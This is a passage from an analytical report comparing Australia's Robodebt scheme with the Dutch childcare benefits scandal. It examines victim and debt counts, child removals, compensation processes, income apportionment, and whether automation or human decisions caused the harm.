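Carney's total of 794,000 is a count of debts. The department raised them against about 526,000 people, an average of one and a half each. The debts totalled A$1.751 billion, or about A$2,205 per debt and A$3,330 per person. Albanese's figure of more than 500,000 victims is consistent with the number of people.

The lower figures come from the government's refund plan and from *Prygodicz v Commonwealth*, a class action that former recipients brought in the Federal Court.

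| Count | What it measures |
|---|---|
| 794,000 debts | All debts under the scheme |
| 526,000 people | Everyone with at least one of those debts |
| 433,000 people | People with debts based on averaging, according to the Federal Court in 2021 |
| 381,000 people | Those among the 433,000 who had paid back some or all of the money |
| 373,000 people | People the government expected to refund when it announced its plan in May 2020 |

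The class action concerned debts based on averaging, while the scheme also raised debts from payslips and other evidence. This probably explains most of the gap between 526,000 and 433,000. The smaller group is 82 per cent of the larger one, close to the 76 per cent of people in the online system whose debts were based on averaging in January 2017.

The debt totals are less consistent. The court put the debts of the 433,000 people at A$1.763 billion, slightly more than the total for all 526,000. The two totals probably come from different extracts of the department's records, so subtracting one from the other would be a mistake.

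A debt of A$2,205 is small in a federal budget, but it is more than eight weeks' income for someone living on the A$530 a fortnight assumed in the earlier example.

### The Dutch counts

By the end of 2025, 69,577 people had applied for recognition as harmed parents, and the recovery operation had accepted 43,753 of them. It had also registered 122,715 children, who qualify for their own payments of €2,000 to €10,000, depending on age.

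These numbers should not change much. Applications closed at the end of 2023, and the ministry's latest progress report, *Voortgangsrapportage hersteloperatie toeslagen over de periode januari t/m juni 2026 (23e VGR)* (2026), describes nearly all assessments as finished. Any further recognitions will come mainly from objections. At the end of 2025, according to the Ministerie van Financiën, about 2,500 objections concerned whether the person was harmed at all.

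The figures support the phrase "hundreds of thousands of people" only for Australia. The Dutch authority harmed tens of thousands of parents. Including their children brings the total to about 166,000, which is a reasonable count of people living in affected families but not of those who received a wrong decision.

The average Dutch award of €40,418 is a poor measure of the size of the debts, because every recognised parent receives at least €30,000, and a parent could qualify for this sum if the authority had wrongly stopped or reclaimed as little as €1,500.

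### Distress and deaths after Robodebt notices

Most of the evidence on how Robodebt affected people's health is testimony. Two mothers told the Royal Commission that their sons had taken their own lives after the department pursued them for debts. Hundreds of people wrote to the court to object to the class action settlement, and many described financial hardship, anxiety and suicidal thoughts.

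People who give evidence or write to a court are likely to be among those who suffered most, so their accounts can't show how common such suffering was. But they are credible about what happened to them. They repeatedly describe receiving a demand for money they could not explain, being asked for payslips that no longer existed, and then getting a call from a debt collector. This probably also distressed people who did not come forward.

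In early 2019 the department told the Senate that 2,030 people had died between July 2016 and October 2018 after it had sent them a first letter. This much-quoted figure is weaker evidence that the letters caused deaths than it appears. Some people in any group of this size will die of illness or accidents over two years, and recipients of disability or sickness payments are in worse health than the general population. The figure did not include causes of death, and the department did not compare these people with similar recipients who had not received a letter. It could in principle have made this comparison, because it worked through its list over several years and at any given time many people on it had not yet been sent a letter.

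The figure therefore does not show whether the letters caused any of the deaths. Suicide usually has several causes, and an unexpected debt may be the last of them. Relatives' testimony and the person's file are better evidence of what led to an individual death than the total is.

### Debt and family breakdown in the Netherlands

The financial harm to Dutch families is easier to establish than the effects on their relationships and health, because much of it resulted from the full-repayment rule and the refusal of payment plans.

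The best statistical work on affected families is *Jeugdbescherming en de toeslagenaffaire* (2022), a Statistics Netherlands (CBS) study of child protection orders. It found that, even before the authority wronged them, these families were more likely than other benefit recipients to have one parent and a low income. Simply comparing them with other families today would therefore overstate the effect of the scandal. The study did not examine effects on mental health, physical health or relationships, which it listed as open questions.

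Elianne Zijlstra, a professor of special education and children's rights at the University of Groningen, says debt and family problems can reinforce each other. She said in *Kinderen toeslagenaffaire willen onderzoek naar hun uithuisplaatsing* (2026), a report by the Dutch current affairs programme EenVandaag, that stress and broken relationships can in turn leave people unable to pay their bills. This is plausible and matches what many parents have said, but nobody has counted how many marriages ended because of the debts.

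### How many children authorities removed

The most serious harm that people attribute to the scandal is the removal of children from their homes. Published counts differ widely:

| Number of children | Period | Who is included |
|---|---|---|
| 1,115 | From 2015 | Children of parents then known to be harmed |
| 1,675 | 2015 to 2021 | The same, after more parents had come forward |
| 2,090 | 2015 to June 2022 | The same, with a further update |
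| 3,104 | Matched in September 2023 | Children of recognised parents for whom someone had requested a removal |
| More than 3,500 | Since 2005 | Children removed through the courts |

The first three counts come from Statistics Netherlands, which counts a child as removed if the child was under a protection order and in residential or foster care at the same time. GGZ Totaal's *Toeslagenaffaire 1675 uithuisgeplaatste kinderen 555 zijn nog steeds niet thuis* notes that the true number is probably higher, because the agency's figures miss removals that took place without a court ruling. The totals rose partly because the period covered became longer and partly because more parents came forward, so the rise is not evidence that removals were becoming more frequent.

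The Minister voor Rechtsbescherming (2024), who was responsible for child protection, told parliament that his ministry got the figure of 3,104 children by matching the personal details of recognised parents with those of children in removal requests. The match also identified 1,878 parents. A court can refuse a request, so the figure may include children who never left home. It omits children whose parents were still waiting for recognition in September 2023.

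The highest figures come from EenVandaag. Its *Woede bij ouders en kinderen toeslagenaffaire* (2026) reported more than 3,500 child removals since 2005, and three months later EenVandaag mentioned recent estimates of nearly 5,000. It makes sense that these numbers are higher, since thousands more parents have gained recognition since 2023 and the earlier counts began only in 2015. But EenVandaag did not explain how either number was calculated, and 3,104 remains the best-documented upper figure.

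EenVandaag also reported that only about 5 per cent of the children have returned to their parents. This is hard to reconcile with the count by Statistics Netherlands, which found about 650 of the 2,090 children still living away from home in June 2022. The gap may be partly because a placement can end without a return, for example when a young person turns 18. According to the minister's letter, there were 36 returns among families helped by a special support team. The team's cases included 858 children who were or had been removed, so about 4 per cent had returned, but this figure covers only families who had asked for help.

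Even a temporary removal could last most of a childhood. One couple told EenVandaag that their two daughters had lived with a foster family, one for 10 years and 9 months and the other for 11 years and 9 months. The younger girl was three months old when she left home.

### Whether the debts caused the removals

The CBS researchers examined whether being a victim raised a family's chance of a child protection order. They took just under 5,000 parents recognised as victims, whom the authority had first wronged between 2012 and 2018. They matched them with families who had also received childcare benefit and had similar backgrounds, incomes and household types, then checked for protection orders in the three years afterwards.

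The victims had more orders than the average benefit recipient, but this was already true before the authority wronged them. They did not have significantly more than the matched families. The researchers also found no evidence of an effect among single parents, people on low incomes or people with a migration background.

This result deserves weight, because it's the only study that asks what would probably have happened to similar families without the wrongful debts. It also has several limitations, most of which the researchers acknowledge:

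- They had no information on how much each family owed, so a parent who had to repay €1,500 counted the same as one who had to repay €50,000.
- They studied protection orders in general and could not analyse removals separately.
- They could include only parents whose cases had gone through a full assessment, about 7,500 of the 25,000 recognised by then.
- They looked no further than three years ahead, while some families took longer to run into serious trouble.

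The comparison group may also have included victims. It consisted of families not registered as victims in July 2022, and the recovery operation has since recognised almost 19,000 more parents. If the operation also recognised people who had suffered no injustice, as the newspaper NRC reported in 2026, the victim group included people who were not victims. Both errors would make the two groups look more alike and could hide a real effect.

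The committee on benefits and removals (Commissie Toeslagen en Uithuisplaatsingen), chaired by Mariëtte Hamer, came to a different conclusion in *Erfenis van onrecht* (2025) ("Legacy of injustice"). According to the legal news site Advocatie (2025), it found that the wrongful recoveries had played a large part in the families' problems and therefore in the removals. The committee spoke with children and parents and analysed case files, but it lacked the statistical data it wanted because Statistics Netherlands had decided not to provide them, as explained in the committee's *Bijlagen Erfenis van onrecht* (2025).

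The two findings are compatible. The statistical study concerns the average family and can't rule out that debts led to removals in particular families, as the researchers point out. The committee could describe how debt, stress and a removal followed one another in the cases it examined, but it could not determine how many of those children would have been removed anyway. The evidence supports the claim that wrongful debts contributed to some removals, but not the common statement that the scandal caused two or three thousand of them.

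### The dispute over the removal files

Many of the children want to know what happened in their own cases, which they cannot learn from a statistical study or a general report. Researchers at the University of Groningen have had a plan since 2022 to re-examine the files, but they need the government's consent.

On 10 September 2026, EenVandaag reported that a committee on removals in youth care would not re-examine individual files for the time being and would give only a general judgement. Parents and children said the government had promised more. Claudia van Bruggen, the state secretary for justice, replied that she had not made a final decision.

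Two weeks later the cabinet announced that it would apologise to the children in January 2027 and begin re-examining files, starting with a limited number, according to Dagblad010's *Excuses aan uithuisgeplaatste kinderen toeslagen in januari* (2026). On 29 September a group of children and relatives handed members of parliament a letter calling for an independent investigation. "Open our files," said Jayla Shanice Opoku, one of those who delivered it. Dagblad010's *Kinderen toeslagenouders willen onderzoek naar uithuisplaatsing* (2026) reports that more than 300 children supported the letter.

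By December the plan sounded less certain. Van Bruggen told EenVandaag that she was considering a trial with a few files in 2027, but wanted to settle the legal framework and privacy safeguards first. She said she had to put the work out to tender and could not just hire the Groningen team. Ongoing cases would have priority. Zijlstra objected that the government could not choose some children and leave out others after such a breach of trust.

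A trial is a sensible way to find out whether old files contain enough information to answer the children's questions. Prioritizing ongoing cases also makes sense, since the outcome could still bring a child home. But four years passed between the Groningen proposal and the first mention of a trial, and Van Bruggen has not said when the other children would get their turn.

### How Australia refunded the debts

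Australia could repay people in bulk because every averaged debt had the same defect, a lack of evidence of what the person earned in each fortnight. The department did not need to check whether a particular debt was also too high. Nobody had to apply or explain what had happened to them, because the department's records showed which debts were based on averaging and how much each person had paid.

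In May 2020, six months after conceding the point in court, the government announced that it would refund 470,000 debts worth A$721 million. It began paying in July. The refunds included even debts based only partly on averaging, and the recovery fees and interest people had paid.

The class action concerned what the government owed people beyond refunds of their own money. The parties settled in November 2020, on the day the trial was due to start. The government agreed to pay A$112 million, including legal costs, mainly to compensate people for the time they had been without their money. It also confirmed the refunds and dropped A$398 million in uncollected debts. The A$112 million comes to about A$280 for each of the roughly 400,000 people who qualified.

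Justice Bernard Murphy approved the settlement in June 2021. By then the department had identified about A$751 million that 381,000 people had paid. Murphy called the scheme a massive failure of public administration, but on the evidence he had seen, he thought it was more likely a blunder than a conspiracy. The settlement did not compensate people for distress, and this was one of the objectors' main complaints.

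The Royal Commission then uncovered the legal warnings of 2014 and showed how officials had concealed them. The applicants' lawyers returned to court, arguing that their clients would not have settled on those terms had they known about the warnings. In September 2025 the government agreed to pay a further A$475 million, plus legal and administrative costs. Divided evenly among the 433,000 people the court counted, this would be about A$1,100 each, or four times the average share in the first settlement.

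The bulk method had two weaknesses. It returned money to some people who had been overpaid, because the government did not try to separate them from the rest. It also counted only the money people had lost, so someone who had repaid A$2,000 without much trouble received about as much as someone driven to despair by a debt of the same size. But it repaid people quickly and did not require them to prove anything to the department that had wronged them.

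### Why the Dutch reviewed each file

The Dutch government could not identify its victims from a single entry in its records. The authority had harmed parents by applying the full-repayment rule, stopping benefits without looking at the individual case, asking for excessive paperwork and refusing payment plans. Many of its recoveries had also been correct, so somebody had to check what had happened to each parent in each year to identify the victims.

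In December 2020 the Dutch government decided that every harmed parent would receive at least €30,000, whatever their loss. But it still had to decide who had been harmed, and this required two rounds of assessment. Parents first had a quick test, which could qualify them for the €30,000. They could then have a full assessment, in which a personal caseworker went through the records year by year, wrote down the parent's account, explained the result and, if the parent was recognised as harmed, apologised on behalf of the government.

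Suppose the authority wrongly reclaimed €10,000 in November 2014, and the caseworker completes the assessment ten years later. The parent gets back the €10,000, plus 25 per cent of it for material damage (€2,500) and €500 for each half-year the problem lasted (€10,000). This comes to €22,500 before interest, so the parent receives the minimum of €30,000 instead. For larger claims, each half-year of delay by the government adds €500.

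Of the 43,674 recognised parents whose full assessment was complete or who had declined one, 26,532 received €30,000 or less and 1,864 received more than €90,000. The awards total about €1.77 billion. The full cost is much higher, because this sum excludes payments for additional damage, payments to children and former partners, debt clearance, municipal support and the operation's staff of about 1,900.

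The first test found no sign of harm for about 14,740 parents whom the full assessment later recognised, a third of the total. The Dutch Ministry of Finance explains that caseworkers had more time and information in the full assessment, and parents had more opportunity to tell their story. Another 5,286 applicants gave up after a negative first test, and some of them would probably have qualified.

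An independent committee advised on every proposed rejection, more than 34,500 cases in all. In 2025 it disagreed with the recovery operation in just over 3 per cent of them. Parents could also object. By the end of 2025 the operation had received 19,903 objections, of which 13,987 concerned the full assessment. It had dealt with 11,200, so about 8,700 were still open. Almost half of the completed cases ended without a formal decision, often because the parent and the operation settled. Where there was a decision, 37 per cent of the objections succeeded at least in part.

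Because the full-repayment rule was a single defect, the Dutch authority could in principle have corrected its effects in bulk by recalculating every year in which it had cut a partly proven benefit to zero. This would have helped parents like the one who could not account for €190, but it would have done little for parents whose documents the authority had lost or never requested, since the records would show no proven costs. The quick Australian remedy was possible because the department lacked evidence that it needed itself, whereas in the Dutch cases the missing evidence was often the parent's, and the records did not show who was at fault for its absence.

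### NRC's finding on wrongful recognition

Gaps in the records also led to the most serious criticism of the recovery operation. In June 2026, NRC reported that the government had wrongly recognised at least 20,000 parents as victims. The newspaper relied on seven people closely involved in the assessments and on internal emails and memos.

NL Times' *Some 20,000 parents wrongly compensated as victims of benefits scandal, sources say* (2026) summarises how this happened. The government had decided that stopping a benefit without first writing to the parent was a sign of bias, because the parent had no chance to respond. Many parents said they had received no letter. At the start of the operation, officials widely assumed that the authority's records of its letters were incomplete, so the government chose to believe the parents. But the records did exist, and early in 2026 the government's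 audit service concluded that there was no doubt about their accuracy. According to NRC's sources, successive state secretaries had known about the records and prevented caseworkers from using them, partly because they feared appearing to mistreat parents again.

Hart van Nederland's *Duizenden toeslagenouders kregen onterecht compensatie, hoeven niets terug te betalen* (2026) adds that this delayed help for people who really had suffered an injustice. At €30,000 each, 20,000 payments would total at least €600 million, about a third of the €1.77 billion in awards.

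The ministry did not explicitly deny the finding at first, and said that it could not draw a well-founded conclusion without reassessing every file. On 3 July the state secretary for the recovery operation gave parliament a fuller reply. She is Sandra Palmen, who had written the 2017 memo on the CAF 11 parents. In her letter, Ministerie van Financiën called NRC's account "incorrect and incomplete" and gave these reasons:

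- The records show only that the authority sent a standard letter, not whether or how the parent responded.
- A missing response is not a separate ground for recognition. It can support a finding of bias, but so can other things, such as an excessive request for documents or a refusal over a trivial irregularity.
- The operation does not register how many parents it recognised because of a missing letter.
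- Only a new full assessment, including the parent's own account, could show whether the recognition was right, and this would cause unrest and delay.

Palmen's first point is sound. The parents in CAF 11 received letters, and many sent documents, but the authority still treated them unlawfully, so a letter on file does not prove that a parent was treated fairly. NRC's figure is also only an estimate by insiders.

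Her reply does not settle the matter. If caseworkers recognised a parent mainly because they believed there had been no letter, and there was one, the main reason for recognition was wrong. Palmen shows that nobody can tell how often this happened, which is a reason to doubt both the official total and NRC's. The government could learn more by reassessing a random sample of parents and guaranteeing that they would keep their money. The figure of 14,740 late recognitions is uncertain for the same reason. The full assessment probably found some victims whom the quick test missed and also accepted some accounts that the letter records would have contradicted.

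*Gezin dat helemaal geen slachtoffer toeslagenschandaal was kreeg toch 7 ton* (2026), an article by the news aggregator Welingelichte Kringen, reports on a 2026 ruling by the Midden-Nederland district court about a family that had received almost €700,000. The court found that, based on what is now known, the family was not a victim of the scandal. The amount is far above the usual award, and little can be inferred from it about other cases.

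Parents who have been recognised will not have to repay anything, and Palmen promised not to reopen their cases. However, caseworkers do use the letter records in objections and court proceedings, and Palmen is considering whether the records can also help prevent errors from carrying over into later payments. A parent whose case is still open may therefore face evidence that the operation ignored in thousands of earlier cases.

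### Additional damage and the 2027 target

Recognised parents can claim compensation for additional damage if they lost more than the standard award covers, such as a house, a business or years of income. By 1 June 2026 more than 20,000 had done so, and the ministry expected about 26,000 in total.

The original route, in which a committee examined each parent's actual losses, was too slow, and Palmen estimated that it would take at least another ten to twenty years. In January 2025 a committee under Chris van Dam had advised the government to use standard amounts instead. Its report, *Minder beloven, meer doen* ("Promise less, do more"), concluded that the government was not keeping its 2020 promise well enough. Parents can now choose between SGH, a foundation that hears their story and works out the damage, and MijnHerstel, an online service run by the ministry. Both use the same standard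 amounts.

Four out of five parents choose SGH, according to Dagblad010's *Vertraging dreigt bij toeslagenherstel, Palmen grijpt weer in* (2026), although it takes about three times as long as MijnHerstel, which can make an offer within a month. The ministry had hoped most would choose MijnHerstel. People who have spent years disputing the results of a government computer system may have good reason to want to talk to someone outside the government, even if they have to wait.

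Parents whose losses exceed the standard amounts can ask for an individual calculation. They must make a plausible case that the benefit problems caused the loss and show how large it was, using some evidence that will be ten or fifteen years old. Compensation schemes commonly require such proof, but here parents must again find old documents to satisfy the authority, a demand that caused much of the original harm.

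Repair is more complicated for the 1,700 or so parents whom a support team is helping in 45 other countries. The Dutch government can clear debts in the Netherlands, but it cannot force foreign creditors to cooperate. Some countries may also count the compensation as wealth and stop a parent's social benefits.

The government wants to finish the financial compensation by the end of 2027. In July 2026 Palmen said the aim was to have compensated all parents by then. By September the target was to have made a proposal to everyone entitled to additional compensation, which would leave time for parents to reject it. SGH was then completing about 300 claims a month and needed to reach at least 675. At the start of July it had about 7,250 open claims, or two years' work at 300 a month, and more were still to come.

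The courts can do little to speed this up. When the government misses a legal deadline, a parent can ask a judge to impose a penalty for each further day of delay. In June 2026 the Council of State concluded that these penalties no longer worked as an incentive. Palmen set up a taskforce in September. Her October letter to parliament on measures to speed up objections and damage claims, *Versnellingsmaatregelen afhandeling bezwaar en aanvullende schade* (2026), describes the 2027 target as "under pressure".

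## What the inquiries said about human review, and whether automation was the cause

The Royal Commission blamed part of Robodebt's harm on the absence of officials from individual decisions, while the 2024 Dutch inquiry blamed officials, judges and politicians who had been involved throughout. Both findings can be right, because the absence of officials caused more harm in Australia than in the Netherlands.

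### How each inquiry reached its conclusion

The Royal Commission's main finding on automation and data matching was that the scheme's early automation, which took officials out of the process, was "a key factor in the harm it did" (quoted in Colquhoun, *The Robodebt Scandal*, 2023). The government had first hoped to use artificial intelligence, but Data61, part of the national science agency, warned that the data might not be good enough, and the department settled for fixed rules. The commission called the system "extremely rigid" because it would keep applying those rules until a person changed them. If the data were wrong, or the rules handled them wrongly, the debts went out with "no review".

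The commission's finding covers only the scheme at its outset, before the changes of February 2017 restored some contact with staff. The commission called automation a key factor but not the only one. It also criticised careless design and the suppression of concerns, and it thought automation could make decisions more consistent and accurate when done well.

Several of the Royal Commission's recommendations are about listening to people already working in the system. It wanted frontline staff to have better ways to report problems, and senior officials to hear about tribunal rulings that raised important legal questions. Hundreds of rulings against averaging had not reached those officials.

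The Dutch inquiry concluded that all three branches of government had been "blind to their inhumane and unjust treatment of citizens", in the words of the Dutch House of Representatives. Its chair, Michiel van Nispen (2024), said when he presented the report that no single bad law had caused all the misery. Several failures had made one another worse, and he described one such sequence:

- Parliament passed the benefits law without a hardship clause, and the cabinet gave the work to a tax authority whose computer system was not ready for it.
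- The authority paid out money on a mass scale without checking first. From 2008 it resorted to large recoveries, well before the "Bulgarian fraud" of 2013.
- Budget cuts left it short of staff, so parents received digital messages and could not reach anyone.
- Courts consistently sided with the authority, which made it more confident in its reading of the law.
- The fraud policy had to pay for itself, so the authority linked more data and stepped up its risk-based checks.
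- To staff those checks, it took people away from the department that handled objections.

The authority added officials to look for parents' mistakes but removed them from work where they might have found the authority's own. A rule based only on whether a human took part would not have detected this difference.

The committee found that most of parliament had failed both as a legislator and as a check on the government, a judgement that is especially credible because the committee's members were MPs. Van Nispen also named people who had resisted, including the Rotterdam judges who kept rejecting the all-or-nothing approach and a whistleblower who continued to handle objections carefully. They helped some parents, but the approach stayed in place.

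### Who was present, and what they could change

The table compares the online version of Robodebt with Dutch practice before the Council of State changed its position in October 2019.

| Stage | Person present | What they could see | What they could change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Making the rule, Australia | Officials and ministers | Some officials knew about averaging and the legal warning, but the final submission to ministers mentioned neither | The whole scheme |
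| Making the rule, Netherlands | Officials, then judges | At first, judges saw mainly parents with almost no proof of payment | The full-repayment rule |
| Selecting the person, Australia | Nobody for each file | Nothing | Nothing |
| Selecting the person, Netherlands | Officials in fraud investigations, nobody in the model's ranking | Tips and inspection reports | Whom to investigate |
| Deciding the debt, Australia | Nobody if the recipient did not reply or accepted the tax figure, otherwise sometimes an officer | Payslips, if the recipient had them | The income figures |
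| Deciding the debt, Netherlands | An official in the cases selected for checking | The application and documents, but not why the model had selected it | Whether to accept the documents, but not the penalty for a small gap |
| Hearing the objection, Australia | Review officers, then tribunal members | One recipient's case | One debt |
| Hearing the objection, Netherlands | Officials, usually without a hearing, then judges | One parent's case, but little about debt collection | One decision, though the Council of State could also change the rule |
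| Collecting, Australia | Staff and private collectors, with software for some deductions | The recorded debt | How the person repaid it |
| Collecting, Netherlands | Officials, with software for routine recoveries | The debt and any label of intent or gross negligence | Whether the parent got a payment plan |

Under Robodebt, often no person was involved in the two stages between making the rule and hearing an objection. An officer at those stages would have helped many recipients. For example, an officer who had asked Mr S, the casual security guard, about his shifts might never have raised his debt.

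An extra Dutch official would have helped less, because the full-repayment rule did not allow officials to overlook even a gap of €190. Only the Council of State both saw individual cases and could change the rule, and it took eight years to do so. Even a reviewer with that power may therefore uphold a bad rule for years.

Monash Lens' *Automation, uncertainty, and the Robodebt scheme* offers a psychological explanation for why so many people in Australia saw the flaws but did not challenge the results. People dislike uncertainty, and a computer's answer relieves it. The resulting tendency to trust automated output, called automation bias, may help explain why the officer upheld Ms H's debt although the department's own files contradicted it. It does not explain why senior officials who knew about the legal objection to averaging kept it from the Ombudsman.

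### Was Robodebt a failure of technology?

Paul Henman, who studies digital government at the University of Queensland, has argued that automation was not the cause. Nataliya Ilyushina takes a similar view in RMIT's *Robodebt Royal Commission final report is handed down*, blaming people's poor judgement about what the machine could do. The software had some technical faults, but its main calculation worked as the designers intended. AIhub's *the flawed algorithm at the heart of robodebt* (2023) points out that algorithms programmed by people are much more predictable than those that learn from data. People could tell without studying the program that it would treat some of the income from a summer job as if it had been earned in winter.

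*Robodebt* (Clarke, Michael and Abbas, 2023) distinguishes between automating an inference, a decision and an action. In the scheme, the inference was that average income showed what someone had earned in a fortnight, the decision was that they owed a debt, and the action was to demand the money. The inference was wrong whether a person or a computer made it. Because the department automated all three steps, nobody had to examine the inference before the demand reached the recipient.

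Clarke and his co-authors also doubt any form of automated decision-making where people may suffer material harm without explanation or recourse. They have a good case for requiring both. Robodebt is weaker evidence against automation itself, because officers who averaged income manually in the 2015–16 version raised debts with the same legal defect.

In public administration, the standard account of such changes comes from Mark Bovens and Stavros Zouridis, in *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (2002). They argue that when an agency automates its decisions, discretion passes from the caseworkers who meet the public to the people who design the system. Rik Peeters and Arjan Widlak have developed this approach in studying the Dutch childcare benefit, focusing on how agencies organise and share data.

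This account describes Robodebt well. A caseworker used to decide whether to ring an employer and whether averaging was justified. After 2016, both decisions still involved human judgement, but the designers had made them in advance for hundreds of thousands of recipients they never met.

Automation explains the full-repayment rule less well. Dutch officials had little room to reduce a debt mainly because of how the tax authority and the courts interpreted the law, and they would have had no more room with paper files. Maarten Bouwmeester's research on the Dutch case examines parliamentary and judicial control, which could have changed that interpretation.

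The Australian Academy of the Humanities suggests that Centrelink staff following the same procedures could have made the same miscalculations, though more slowly and perhaps with more chance for people to object.

### Income apportionment

For about three decades, Centrelink staff used "income apportionment" when a payslip did not show which days a person had worked. If the pay period overlapped two Centrelink fortnights, they divided the pay evenly over the days in the period and assigned part of it to each fortnight. But until December 2020, the law generally required them to count income in the fortnight when the person first earned, derived or received it.

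Iain Anderson (2023) gives an example in *Lessons in lawfulness*, his statement as Commonwealth Ombudsman. A casual worker earns A$1,120 in one Centrelink fortnight and A$280 in the next, but has a single payslip for A$1,400 covering one week of each fortnight. Apportionment assigns A$700 to each fortnight. The table adds the benefit calculation, using the same assumed benefit of A$530 and income test as the earlier Robodebt example.

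| | First fortnight | Second fortnight | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual earnings | A$1,120 | A$280 | A$1,400 |
| Apportioned earnings | A$700 | A$700 | A$1,400 |
| Benefit due on actual earnings | A$0 | A$439.40 | A$439.40 |
| Benefit due on apportioned earnings | A$187.40 | A$187.40 | A$374.80 |

Someone who had reported correctly would appear to owe A$64.60. In *Miscalculation*, a briefing for Australia's Parliamentary Library, Klapdor calculates an apparent debt of A$62.70 in a similar example using March 2020 payment rates.

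The mistake resembles income averaging, but it is usually much smaller because a payslip covers a week to a month, while the tax data covered up to a year. The payslip is also evidence that the person earned the money at about that time.

The Department of Social Services' *Resolution Approach to Income Apportionment* (2025) estimates that staff may have used the method to calculate 5.5 million debts, held by about 3 million people and totalling A$4.4 billion. The average debt is A$810 and the median A$330. Only a manual check can show whether a debt was calculated this way. In a sample of 970 debts, about 63 per cent were affected, which would mean roughly 3.5 million overall. When staff recalculated debts in the sample, about two-thirds fell and a third rose, and the median change was less than A$100. In more than 90 per cent of cases, the person still owed something.

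The department's records go back to 1993, so 3.5 million affected debts would average about 125,000 a year. Robodebt raised about 180,000 a year. The comparison is rough because the sample covered only debts from after 2003, but it shows that an agency can produce hundreds of thousands of unlawful debts without a program like Robodebt.

Staff had a spreadsheet that averaged the earnings and passed the results to the recipient's record, so they did not do all the arithmetic by hand. According to Services Australia's *Earnings Apportionment Tool (EAT)*, the spreadsheet is "not a decision making tool", and staff must decide whether to apply its results. The guidance does not give the date the tool was introduced, so it is unclear how many of the debts involved it. Income apportionment can therefore help test whether automated decisions were the cause, but not whether software in general was.

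Second, some of these debts came from Robodebt. Klapdor writes that many Robodebt-era debts based on payslips or bank statements, rather than tax data, were probably apportioned. The overlap is too small to change the result, because even if the 5.5 million included all 794,000 debts raised under Robodebt, they would make up only about a seventh of the total. The potentially affected debts are 19 years old on average, so many are much older than the scheme.

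### Why staff did not notice

Officers here had more information than the Robodebt program. They could read the payslip, question the recipient and count each day's pay separately if the payslip listed it. But they had learned a mistaken reading of the law, and examining another payslip would not have revealed the mistake. Klapdor reports that the department told parliament it could not establish when or why the practice began.

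The problem came to light in October 2020, when Senator Rex Patrick questioned officials at a parliamentary hearing. In February 2021 the Administrative Appeals Tribunal ordered recalculations in two cases. The agencies sought outside legal advice in March and paused many reviews from July. A few rulings thus led them to re-examine the rule, whereas hundreds of rulings on Robodebt had not. By then the government had conceded the Amato case and settled the Robodebt class action, which may have made officials more willing to listen.

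The agencies were still slow. Services Australia did not tell the Ombudsman until early 2023, although his office had been investigating complaints about the delays. *Accountability in Action*, his second report that year (Anderson, 2023), criticised the agencies for not yet knowing how many people were affected. Two people convicted in matters involving income apportionment were still in custody that November. They may not have been innocent, but their cases show how serious the consequences of a calculated debt could be.

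Anderson accepted that the agencies had genuinely misunderstood the law, whereas they had started and continued Robodebt without legislative changes they knew were necessary. That difference matters for blame, but neither good faith nor human involvement protected people from an unlawful rule.

### The 2025 legislation

In July 2025 the Full Federal Court of Australia accepted the department's preferred way of recalculating the debts. If a decision-maker cannot work out in which fortnight someone earned money, the ruling allows them to count it when the person received it. That settled the law but left millions of old debts unresolved. The department considered cancelling and refunding all of them, but people had already repaid about A$4 billion, much of which they probably owed. Recalculating each debt would have required recipients, employers and banks to find records, often decades old.

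The Parliament of Australia's *Social Security and Other Legislation Amendment (Technical Changes No. 2) Act 2025* (2025) instead retrospectively makes the old method, income apportionment, lawful from 1 July 1991 to 6 December 2020. The Act expressly excludes the averaging of tax data under Robodebt, according to the Senate Community Affairs Legislation Committee (2025). For any new decisions about those years, officials must use evidence of when the person earned the money if it is good enough. If they know only the pay period, they must apportion the income, and otherwise they must count it when the person received it.

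People with affected debts from 20 September 2003 onward can apply for a payment of up to A$600 without finding old payslips. Applications opened on 30 January 2026 and close on 29 January 2027. Services Australia has begun restarting recovery of paused debts, with letters going out from June 2026, according to its *Information about income apportionment*.

This is probably a reasonable settlement for most people, since the typical error was under A$100. It is less satisfactory for anyone whose debt was far too high. The Act preserves certain rights to sue, but few people will go to court over an old debt of a few hundred dollars. The settlement also requires people to apply, though they may not know that the method affected them, whereas Robodebt victims received their refunds without applying.

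### What automation added

Automation made it affordable to pursue files that had previously cost too much to check. Internal emails in Right to Know's *Remediation of Debts* (2023), a collection released under freedom of information law, show that by early September 2023 staff examining debts for the apportionment sample were spending an average of 1 hour 28 minutes on investigation and another 4 hours 43 minutes on each recalculation. At that rate, 20,000 cases would take about 124,000 hours, or a week's work for some 3,300 full-time employees. Ordinary cases would probably take less time, because these debts were old and the exercise was unfamiliar. But the figures help explain why a department that wanted to save money removed its staff from the process.

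The same emails show that even careful manual work can be inaccurate. Quality checks rejected three early recalculations, including one that had increased a debt by A$25,779.41. Of 798 debts involving employment income, only 79 had enough evidence on file for staff to recalculate them, and more officials could not have made up for the missing payslips.

Software also let the errors spread faster than the department received and acted on complaints. Nearly 100,000 people had debts based on averaging by late January 2017, less than five months after the full launch of the online system. At their old pace, compliance staff would have opened about 8,000 files in that time, and they would have spoken to many of the recipients before deciding anything. A slower process would have given the department more time to notice the problem, though it might not have made officials more willing to fix it.

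Training, guidelines and case law can make thousands of people repeat a mistake, so uniform error is not unique to automation. Robodebt applied the same default to everyone who failed to respond, while an officer might have made an exception. But the Dutch full-repayment rule was also uniform, and so was the misunderstanding behind apportionment.

Averaging made Robodebt's debts unlawful, and automation greatly increased their number. Without the online system, Robodebt might have continued manually, with about an eighth as many cases a year as the department planned for the online version. Without averaging, the same software could have sent the same number of letters, and many would still have caused distress, but the department would have needed real evidence before raising a debt.

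Automation contributed less in the Netherlands. Even without the model, the authority's full-repayment rule would have ruined families through fraud investigations and ordinary settlements. If the authority had kept the model but calculated debts proportionally, a selected parent who could not prove €190 of childcare costs would have owed a small sum.

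## Which existing rules would have required a human decision

Canada and the European Union have rules meant to keep people involved in automated decisions, and Australia has been developing its own since the Royal Commission. Whether these rules apply depends on the kind of software or the seriousness of the decision. None requires an official to decide when the number of people affected exceeds a set limit.

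Most of the existing rules came too late to apply to either scheme, so testing them means imagining they had been in force. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the exception. It has applied since 25 May 2018, so it covered the last year and a half that the Dutch risk-scoring model was in use.

### The GDPR and fully automated decisions

Article 22 of the GDPR prohibits, in principle, even a single decision based "solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects on a person or affects them in a similarly significant way. The prohibition still applies if an official merely approves the computer's result, because guidelines from the EU's data protection authorities require review by someone with the authority and competence to change the outcome.

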